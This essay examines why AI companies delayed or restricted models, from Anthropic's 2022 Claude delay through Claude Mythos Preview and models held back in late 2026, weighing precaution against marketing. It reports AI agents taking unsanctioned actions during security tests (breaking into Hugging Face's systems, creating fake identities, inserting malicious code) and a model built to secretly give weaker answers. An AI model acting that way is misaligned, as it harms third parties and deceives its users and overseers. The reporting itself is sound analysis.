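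The reasons are compatible, since a chatbot far ahead of anything on the market is the most likely to start a race. But the emphasis shifted, as Anthropic's 2023 explanation did not mention money, while Amodei, on a podcast reported by NDTV, called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars.

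These losses are easier to see now than in 2022. Amodei knew, according to Perrigo, that releasing Claude could bring fame and fortune, but ChatGPT had not yet revealed how much demand there was. What a sacrifice shows about a company's motive depends on what the company expected to lose. A small startup might also have struggled to serve millions of users, or to hold its lead once Google and Microsoft responded. Anthropic probably gave up something valuable, but the billions reflect how the market later developed rather than what Amodei knowingly turned down.

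The delay gained little time, because ChatGPT appeared about three months after the decision and the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. He said on the podcast that "probably the world gained a few months", but that depends on whether an earlier Claude would have caused the same excitement. It is also uncertain whether those months were useful. ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and they might have paid attention sooner if Claude had come first.

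Amodei said that, despite the public silence, a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were. Some people in the field have speculated that OpenAI's staff heard about Claude and developed ChatGPT partly in response, though no public evidence confirms this. If that happened, the secret delay failed to prevent the pressure it was meant to prevent.

### Praise from a rival's board

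In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, CSET's report on costly signals, used Anthropic's delay of Claude as an example of how a company can show that it takes safety seriously. Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, was a director of strategy at CSET and also sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. She and her co-authors wrote that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off, and had risked losing revenue to promote better norms in the industry. They thought the system card OpenAI published alongside GPT-4 was a less successful signal.

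*Decoding Intentions* gives a sound account of what the delay cost Anthropic, but a signal only works on people who know about it. In 2022, the public, policymakers and most of Anthropic's competitors didn't know there was a chatbot to withhold, so the delay could not have reassured them or set them an example. It became a signal only when Anthropic disclosed it in March 2023, and by then the company was about to start selling Claude. The paper therefore makes a better case for Anthropic's sincerity than for its influence on others.

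Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was angry about the report. The report criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that the product may have triggered, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman met Toner and then described their disagreement in an email that the New York Times obtained. He complained that she had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a leak of users' data. Futurism quotes him as writing, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

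Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board, according to a Times report relayed by The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. A source told the New Yorker that he had set board members against one another to do it. In November, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner resigned.

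The conflict went beyond the report. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. When Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, his lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

This suggests that a reputation for restraint had become valuable, although it isn't evidence of why Anthropic withheld Claude. Altman, the head of the leading AI company, thought that an unfavourable comparison in a think tank's report could do damage. However, his stated complaint was that one of his board members had criticized OpenAI during an investigation, and he might have been just as angry if she had never mentioned Anthropic.

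### What silence can prove

Anthropic told the public nothing in 2022, so it can't have been seeking publicity at the time. It might have planned to reveal its restraint later, but that would have been a poor gamble, because a competitor could have released something better first and made the secret model look late.

The silence is much weaker evidence for precaution. Companies often keep unfinished products secret, and a startup with about 50 employees could have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computers or doubts about whether customers would pay. The evidence that Anthropic waited out of fear comes mainly from what Amodei and the company have said since, though their account fits the company's earlier reluctance to publish research on making models more capable.

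Withholding a model silently can still generate publicity later. At CFR, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing" and asked for specific examples of how it affected the company's products. Amodei cited the Claude delay as one example, which was a fair answer and also good marketing. Perrigo reports that the delay led many people in the AI safety community to consider Amodei more credible than other executives.

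When a company makes use of a decision years later, its original reasons don't change, but it has a motive to tell the story favorably. Outsiders have little to check that story against. They can't test the 2022 model to see how far ahead it was, and they hear only about the delays a company wants to mention. If Anthropic had held back another model because it performed badly, it would have had no reason to say so.

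OpenAI's delay of the GPT-3 paper is in one respect a clearer case of precaution, because OpenAI did not publicize the delay as a sign of its own restraint. Shevlane's account of it comes from an anonymous employee, who thought the delay was too short to matter.

### Deep research: a restriction in a technical document

OpenAI again said little in February 2025, when it restricted access to deep research, a tool that spends several minutes searching the web and then writes a report with references. Subscribers could use it in ChatGPT, but developers couldn't build it into their own software through the API. OpenAI explained in the tool's system card, published on 25 February, that it was reconsidering how it assessed the risk that people would use AI to persuade others on a large scale. The technology site TechCrunch reported the restriction, but OpenAI did not use it to promote the tool.

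The evidence of danger was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, the deep research model wrote more persuasive arguments than the company's earlier models, but not more persuasive ones than people did. It was the best at talking another model, GPT-4o, into making a payment, but worse than GPT-4o itself at getting GPT-4o to reveal a code word. OpenAI thought deep research was a poor tool for mass disinformation because it was slow and expensive to run, but the company wanted to study other risks first, including messages tailored to individuals.

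The restriction went further than OpenAI's own rules required. Its Preparedness Framework for severe risks then included persuasion among the dangers it tracked. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that the framework barred it from deploying a model whose risk remained "High" or "Critical" after safeguards. The company had rated deep research "Medium" for persuasion.

The restriction also suited the danger reasonably well, because a developer with API access can automate thousands of requests, while a person using ChatGPT can ask for only one report at a time. In later experiments, AI persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which deep research was built to do. But OpenAI already sold API access to GPT-4o and other persuasive models that were faster and cheaper, so a propagandist who couldn't get deep research would have lost little.

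A shortage of computing power could also explain the decision. Two days after OpenAI published the system card, Altman said that the company had run out of graphics processors and would have to stagger the launch of another model, GPT-4.5. Deep research used a lot of computing power, and OpenAI could limit how many reports each ChatGPT subscriber requested. Nothing shows that this was the real reason. If it was, persuasion was an odd excuse, since OpenAI could have cited the shortage, as it did with GPT-4.5.

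In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as forbidding political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. On 26 June, it released two deep research models through the API. The company is not known to have published the persuasion research it had given as its reason for waiting.

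This order of events gives more reason to doubt that the restriction was justified than to doubt that OpenAI was sincere. The company may have studied the question privately and concluded that persuasion should not be grouped with threats such as biological weapons. Outsiders can see only that it changed the rule and then released the product. If OpenAI had said in February what result would allow a release, outsiders could have checked whether it got that result.

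### gpt-oss: three weeks of extra tests

OpenAI was much more public about its next delay. In the spring of 2025, it promised to publish the weights of a capable language model within months. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the model "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and said customers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own computers. Competition was probably another reason. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted worldwide attention by publishing the weights of a strong model, and Altman had said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models.

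OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model twice. In June, Altman said the model needed more time because the research team had done something unexpected and impressive, and he didn't mention any danger. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced another delay for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that OpenAI couldn't pull the weights back once they were out.

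On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that did very well on programming tests. Some observers suspected that this release was the real cause of the delay. OpenAI would have been embarrassed to return to open models with one that looked weaker than a free Chinese competitor, and a few more weeks might let it improve the model's scores.

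The suspicion is plausible but rests mainly on the timing. OpenAI published two models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned, which was enough time to adjust a model but probably not to train a larger one from scratch. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had about 117 billion weights, roughly a ninth as many as Kimi K2. OpenAI had designed it to run on a single powerful graphics processor, so it was competing for somewhat different users.

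OpenAI also offered evidence for its safety explanation. With the models, it published a study of what might happen if someone deliberately trained gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. Its researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests. Both versions did worse than o3, a model available only through OpenAI's own services, and o3 was below the risk level that OpenAI called "High". The biology version was at most slightly more capable than other models whose weights were already public. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would not add much to the danger.

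OpenAI had already argued for this kind of test in 2024, when it wrote in a submission to the US government that anyone assessing an open model should test how a malicious person could modify it, including by further training. This makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the tests in July as an excuse. But it also means the company had known for more than a year that it would need them, so it could have started the work well before Altman announced the delay. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, ran the experiments itself.

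Competitors' releases could also have affected the safety decision directly. The study compared gpt-oss-120b with published models, including Chinese ones, so the better Moonshot's Kimi K2 was, the less risk OpenAI's model would add. Kimi K2's release therefore eased the safety concern about going ahead, although it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait.

OpenAI's internal records could do much to settle the matter. If the weights it published in August were the ones it had been ready to publish in July, it used the three weeks for testing. If it trained the model further, the records should show whether it did so to make the model safer or to raise its scores.

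## Claude Mythos Preview: a model offered only to chosen organizations in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it did not plan to offer to the public. OpenAI, by contrast, had held back gpt-oss for three weeks and then published it. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to attack them. Anthropic gave access only to organizations that would use it for defence.

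A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, steal data or take control. An exploit is a working method of doing so. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's makers don't yet know about, and so have had no days to repair. Skill at finding zero-days helps both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can use them. Both sides of the 2019 dispute over GPT-2 had borrowed their arguments from computer security, but the dispute over Mythos Preview was about computer security itself, and outsiders could check the company's warning by counting the flaws.

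### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access.

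Anthropic offered these organizations up to $100 million in credits to use the model, an average of just under $2 million each. After using up the credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Of this, $2.5 million went to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

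The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since a list price normally includes some profit. They also resembled a free trial, because large companies could get used to the model and already knew what they would pay for it later. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a further interest in the project because all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

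Anthropic said it wanted everyone to be able to use models of this class eventually, but that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try and improve these safeguards on a forthcoming model in its less capable Opus line. It also promised to report within 90 days on what the project had learned. This was more specific than OpenAI's promise in 2019 to discuss GPT-2 again in six months. However, Anthropic named no test that the safeguards had to pass, and it would judge for itself whether they were good enough.

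No earlier rule obliged Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic states in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The main risks it assessed under the policy were chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and automated research, and it judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than keeping an old promise would have been. But a company that wanted to appear bound by its principles would have had little reason to disclose that it was free to release the model.

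Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before letting them use it widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, its first such review.

The public heard about the model earlier than Anthropic intended. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that human error and a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post. In it, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The leak shows Anthropic hadn't added the warning at the last minute. But the company wrote the draft for publication, so the draft isn't evidence of what staff said privately.

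Anthropic extended the project to more organizations in June. In October it announced that members would move into a larger programme with three levels of access, which security professionals could apply for.

### What testers and partners found

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. According to Anthropic, the model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

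Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, noted that 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and that Anthropic had not reported how many had been validated. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of many of its findings. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. It doesn't reveal the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding in April, but not that the flaw is serious. The people who maintain the software still have to judge that.

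The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published the results of its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In some tests, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a person about 20 hours, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

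An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the 30% success rate precisely. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

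*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version did better a month later, finishing the same network attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had previously completed, in three of ten. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. The tests support Anthropic's claim of a large advance but also show that a competitor was close behind.

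### Firefox and curl

The strongest evidence from a partner comes from Mozilla, which makes the web browser Firefox. Mozilla had already searched Firefox's code with Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic sold at the time, and fixed 22 security flaws as a result. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the next release fixed 271 more.

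Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) adds that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity, meaning that an attacker could exploit them if a user visited a malicious page. The model found more vulnerabilities than Mozilla had repaired in all of 2025, when it averaged 21.5 a month, or about 258 for the year.

The jump from 22 to 271 is only a rough measure of the difference between the two models. Mozilla had built an automated process around Mythos Preview, and may also have searched more code or become better at using AI. But Opus 4.6 went first and should have found the easiest flaws, which makes the second number more impressive. A single severe flaw is usually not enough for a complete attack, because Firefox runs each website in a separate compartment and attackers have to combine several flaws to get out of it.

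Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it wasn't a disinterested witness, but it had little reason to exaggerate the number of security flaws in its own browser. It also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them, a less dramatic observation than Anthropic might have liked. In Mozilla's experience, the model matched the best researchers and saved months of their time.

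Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, had a different experience. Curl is a program for transferring data that runs on more than twenty billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that the Linux Foundation's security project offered him access to the model. He signed a contract and waited for weeks, but in the end someone else ran the search for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, his team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Of the others, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

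Stenberg wrote that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. But he acknowledged that the earlier tools had been used first, when there were more easy flaws to find, and that he could judge the model only on his own code. Curl is small, with 176,000 lines of code, and its developers have rewritten the average line about four times.

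Stenberg had more evidence by November, when he wrote *curl on OSS-Scanner* about a free Anthropic service that searches important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported 45 in curl, and his team confirmed five, none above low severity. The team had raised its standards for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed, and Stenberg didn't know which model Anthropic had used. Curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources in 2026. Anthropic's searches had contributed only a handful of these, while many other people were finding flaws with whatever AI tools they had.

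The two cases are compatible. A browser is much larger and more complicated than curl and offers attackers more ways in. A powerful model will find more flaws in a program that still has many than in one that people have already checked carefully with similar tools. Firefox matters more for judging the danger, since an attacker can choose the most promising target. Curl shows that careful use of older tools had already removed much of the danger in at least one important program.

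### Whether cheaper models could do the same

If models already on the market could find the same flaws, withholding Mythos Preview protected nobody. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* is the best-known attempt to show this. Fort took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, cut out the relevant code and asked eight models, including small, cheap ones with public weights, whether anything was wrong with it. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. One of them was OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only the larger gpt-oss model explained it fully.

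Fort concluded that the advantage in this field comes more from the system that chooses code for the model to examine and checks its answers than from the model itself. He said he had not shown that cheap models could find and exploit such flaws from start to finish. He had chosen the right code for them and had not asked them to carry out an attack.

After publication, a reader asked whether the models could tell when a flaw had been fixed. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 trials. This was a hard test because the repaired code closely resembled the original. But even a much lower rate of false alarms would be a problem in a large program, where most warnings could be wrong because there is far more sound code than flawed code. GPT-2 detectors had the same problem on a large website. As Fort argued,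 a good system can filter out many of the false alarms by testing each warning, but that system must first be built.

The code-scanning company Semgrep tried something closer to a real search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), describes the result. Semgrep gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and open models tools and the whole file containing each flaw, and told them to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed to the right part of the file. Fort's prompts had been more helpful, and the one about OpenBSD had hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. His team later built a system that found the FreeBSD flaw with a cheap model, but the team did not claim to have found the OpenBSD one.

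A stronger claim of replication came in August in *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the organization that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. A researcher reported reproducing Anthropic's findings with commercial models and a specialized workflow. This supports Fort's argument about the importance of the surrounding system. But by then Anthropic had published its examples, and commercial models had improved since April, so the result is weaker evidence of what an attacker could have done in the spring.

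GPT-5.5 is a better comparison than the small models, because anyone could use it within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that recent tests suggested it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. The forum essay disputes this, arguing that the tests on which the two models looked similar measured general hacking or work with known flaws, and that two other tests showed a clear difference. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better at spotting flaws by reading a website's code. ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in a browser component into attacks, showed an even larger gap.

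| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws (run by Anthropic) | 83.1% | Claude Opus 4.6: 66.6% |
| Simulated network attack (run by the British institute) | 22 of 32 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps |
| ExploitBench: taking full control by means of browser flaws | 16 to 18 of 41 flaws | GPT-5.5: 1 or 2 |

XBOW and ExploitBench also noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with it, which would narrow the gap on easier targets but probably not on the hardest ones.

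Mythos Preview was therefore considerably better than other models at one dangerous task, turning hidden flaws into working attacks, and less exceptional at the rest. Releasing it without safeguards would have added real danger in April and less by May, but that danger was never as unique as readers of the announcement might have thought.

### The charge of marketing

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". OpenAI was Anthropic's main competitor, so he had a reason to belittle a model that his customers couldn't get from him. Within weeks, OpenAI adopted a similar restriction. On 7 May, it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer limits on security work, only to defenders it had vetted. This doesn't prove Altman wrong, since he could object to how Anthropic talked about the danger and still take the danger seriously. But it makes it hard to read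 his remark as a claim that no restriction was necessary.

The Batch, which had no rival model to sell, compared Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in an April article. It saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in the announcement but allowed that the caution might be justified. Its best argument was that Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepared a commercial version, as long as Mythos Preview outperformed its competitors. If so, the delay was weak evidence that Anthropic saw a danger, because a company that saw none would also have had little to lose by waiting.

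That argument became somewhat weaker during May. With GPT-5.5 on sale, customers who wanted a model of this strength had an alternative, and each further week of waiting could cost Anthropic sales. Anthropic waited until June, which is consistent with sincere concern about safety but also with a product that wasn't ready.

Several security specialists were harsher than The Batch. Stenberg, who had thanked Anthropic for the free search, called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". According to the forum essay, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called it marketing hype in a video, relying mainly on Fort's experiments. But in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) described Mozilla's count as "an extraordinary number". The essay also reports that Schneier apparently advises AISLE, which published Fort's work. AISLE sells its own AI system for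 finding flaws, so it could lose business if customers believed that only Mythos could do the job.

The supporters had interests too. Anthropic's partners received free credits, and some earn money when customers use its models. Of the main sources, the British institute and Stenberg seem to have had the least to gain from either conclusion. The institute measured what the model could do to a vulnerable network, while Stenberg saw what it contributed to a program that was already in very good condition.

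Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued in *Claude Mythos* that withholding the model was a justified precaution. OpenAI's 2019 decision, by contrast, seemed to him reasonable at the time but based on a vague fear. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, he argued, anyone with a credit card could have obtained exploits for almost all the world's software. This goes further than the evidence, since the British tests didn't cover well-defended systems and the model found almost nothing in curl. But Mowshowitz was right that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, could identify a specific danger. It had found flaws in particular programs, and the makers of those programs could confirm and fix them.

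Anthropic was reportedly short of computers, which may also explain why it limited access. Stratechery had argued that offering the model to subscribers would have made an existing shortage much worse. A company in that position might limit access for a while even if the model were harmless. The shortage could explain the high price, which discourages casual use, but not why Anthropic gave away up to $100 million worth of scarce capacity, or why it chose people who maintain software over whoever would pay most. Free trials for large companies could bring in revenue later, but Anthropic would have expected little from volunteers like Stenberg.

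The contents of the announcement are stronger evidence of a wish for attention than the restriction is. Defenders needed to know that such models were coming and how to get help, but not that Mythos Preview had the highest scores yet on a range of programming tests. The system card also had a new "Impressions" section, with outputs that Anthropic's staff had found striking or amusing. These showed readers something about the model's character but had nothing to do with protecting software.

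Anthropic also had political aims. It wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, and it invited other companies to help set standards for the industry. Part of the publicity may have been meant to establish a norm, as with GPT-2.

### Fable 5 and the June order

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released an updated version of the model as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, at first selected partners in Project Glasswing, and as Claude Fable 5 for everyone. According to *Behold Mythos!* in The Batch, the two were the same model with different safeguards. Programs called classifiers checked each request to Fable 5 and flagged those about subjects such as computer security, biology and chemistry. Fable 5 could then refuse to answer, or pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and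 tell the user it had done so.

Both new models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. One would expect a price cut that large if Anthropic had found more computing power or made the model cheaper to run, but it could also have been a response to competition.

Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers to requests for help with building highly capable AI, without telling the user. It disclosed the practice in the system card. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the policy so that Fable 5 would either refuse openly or hand the request over to another model, as with the other sensitive subjects.

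This restriction didn't address the danger that Anthropic had named in April. It might have served a different safety aim, because some people at AI companies fear that models will speed up the development of more dangerous ones. But it also hindered competitors, as did the block on requests connected with distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The Batch objected that people should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose, and compared the limit on AI development to Microsoft forbidding developers to write rival programs on Windows. Of all Anthropic's restrictions, these two fit a commercial motive best, whereas the limits on computer security protected no obvious business of Anthropic's and made the product less useful to many programmers.

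The Batch had nevertheless become more sympathetic. It noted that some people still saw the emphasis on safety as a way to persuade the market that Anthropic had the most powerful technology, but it considered it reasonable to sell the public a version with safeguards and limit access to the full one while security teams continued their work.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take both models offline by using export controls, which restrict the supply of American technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that the government had in practice begun to license AI models, although its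 official policy disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Neither case is much evidence of the company's motive, because neither company was acting freely. The order is also weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. Officials may have known things the public did not, but a government can restrict technology for reasons of trade, foreign policy or politics, and the models were available again after 19 days.

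The order does show that calling a product dangerous can badly hurt a company's business. If officials respond to alarming claims by taking models off the market, making such claims is risky, and a company has a reason not to exaggerate. From June onwards, every AI company could see that risk. Anthropic couldn't have known in April that the order would come, and its warning may not have caused it. But it had been discussing the model's hacking ability with US officials at the time, so it must have known that they were paying attention.

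### A precaution that was also a launch

The schedule alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was acting from precaution or planning a product launch. Between April and June, Anthropic found a dangerous capability, let defenders use it first, developed safeguards and then released a guarded version, as a company acting purely from precaution could have done. But a company planning a product launch could have followed almost the same schedule, with an early announcement, a free trial for major customers, a published price and a general release two months later.

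Some details suggest precaution. Anthropic said in April that it needed safeguards to block dangerous outputs, and it released Fable 5 with such safeguards. It kept its promise not to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It kept Mythos 5 restricted even after the headlines, and in October it was still asking security professionals to apply for access. A company that wanted only attention would have gained little by keeping these limits, although selling different levels of access can also be profitable.

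The timing is less reassuring, because nine weeks is a short time to repair the world's software when 99% of the known flaws were still open at the start. Anthropic also released Fable 5 about four weeks before its 90-day report on the project was due. If the delay had been mainly to let defenders finish, one would expect the company to have published evidence of their progress first. That evidence mattered less if the delay was for developing safeguards, because the classifiers were supposed to keep attackers from using the model's full abilities even if repairs were incomplete. Anthropic had given both reasons, but it had made only the safeguards a condition for release.

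How justified the release was therefore depends on how well the classifiers worked, and Anthropic warned that they were imperfect. A classifier has to stop attackers without blocking the many programmers with innocent questions about security, and users often find ways around filters. The Batch found no independent evaluation of Mythos 5 when it reported on the launch, so outsiders had no quick way to compare what vetted users could do with what an attacker could get from Fable 5.

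Anthropic might have withheld the model even if nobody had been watching, since it kept quiet about the first Claude in 2022. It couldn't have run Project Glasswing in complete secrecy, though, because more than 50 organizations had to know about the model and the leaked draft had already revealed it. If Anthropic had seen no danger, a shortage of computers might still have led it to introduce the model slowly, but probably not to build a programme around people who repair software. The danger best explains who got the model first and what Fable 5 would not do, while commercial interests better explain the tone of the announcement and perhaps how soon the wait ended.

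## Models kept back in late 2026 because they could not be trusted

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with them. In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to worry more about harm that nobody had asked for. By then, many customers used language models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, running programs and visiting websites. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut can do damage even if its user is honest. Alignment is the researchers' term for the problem of making a model do what people intend.

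In 2019 OpenAI had only forecasts of misuse, but by late 2026 there had been incidents. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts published models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during security tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

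### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In the August edition, it disclosed that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5 and said it had no current plans to release this model, which it called Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). It did not say the model was too dangerous to sell, though readers could easily conclude that. The improvement was also fairly small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A company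 might reasonably skip a public launch for a gain of that size.

Model 2 is therefore little evidence of precaution. It is also little evidence of a wish for publicity, since Anthropic gave the model a placeholder name and described it in a long technical document. Anthropic may have lost some sales, but it kept much of the model's value, because its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

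In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because models now get nearly everything right on its most concrete tests, so those tests can no longer measure improvements. The company has to rely on softer evidence, such as asking employees how much the model helps them.

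METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already questioned such evidence when it reviewed the section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended surveying more employees and giving them more precise answers to choose from. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. It noted that more evidence had appeared since.

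### The limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra before the model was finished. On 7 August it told Axios, ahead of other outlets, that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

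"Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model reaches the level in computer security if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

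On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach this level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn browser flaws into attacks, and on which Mythos Preview had done very well in the spring. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

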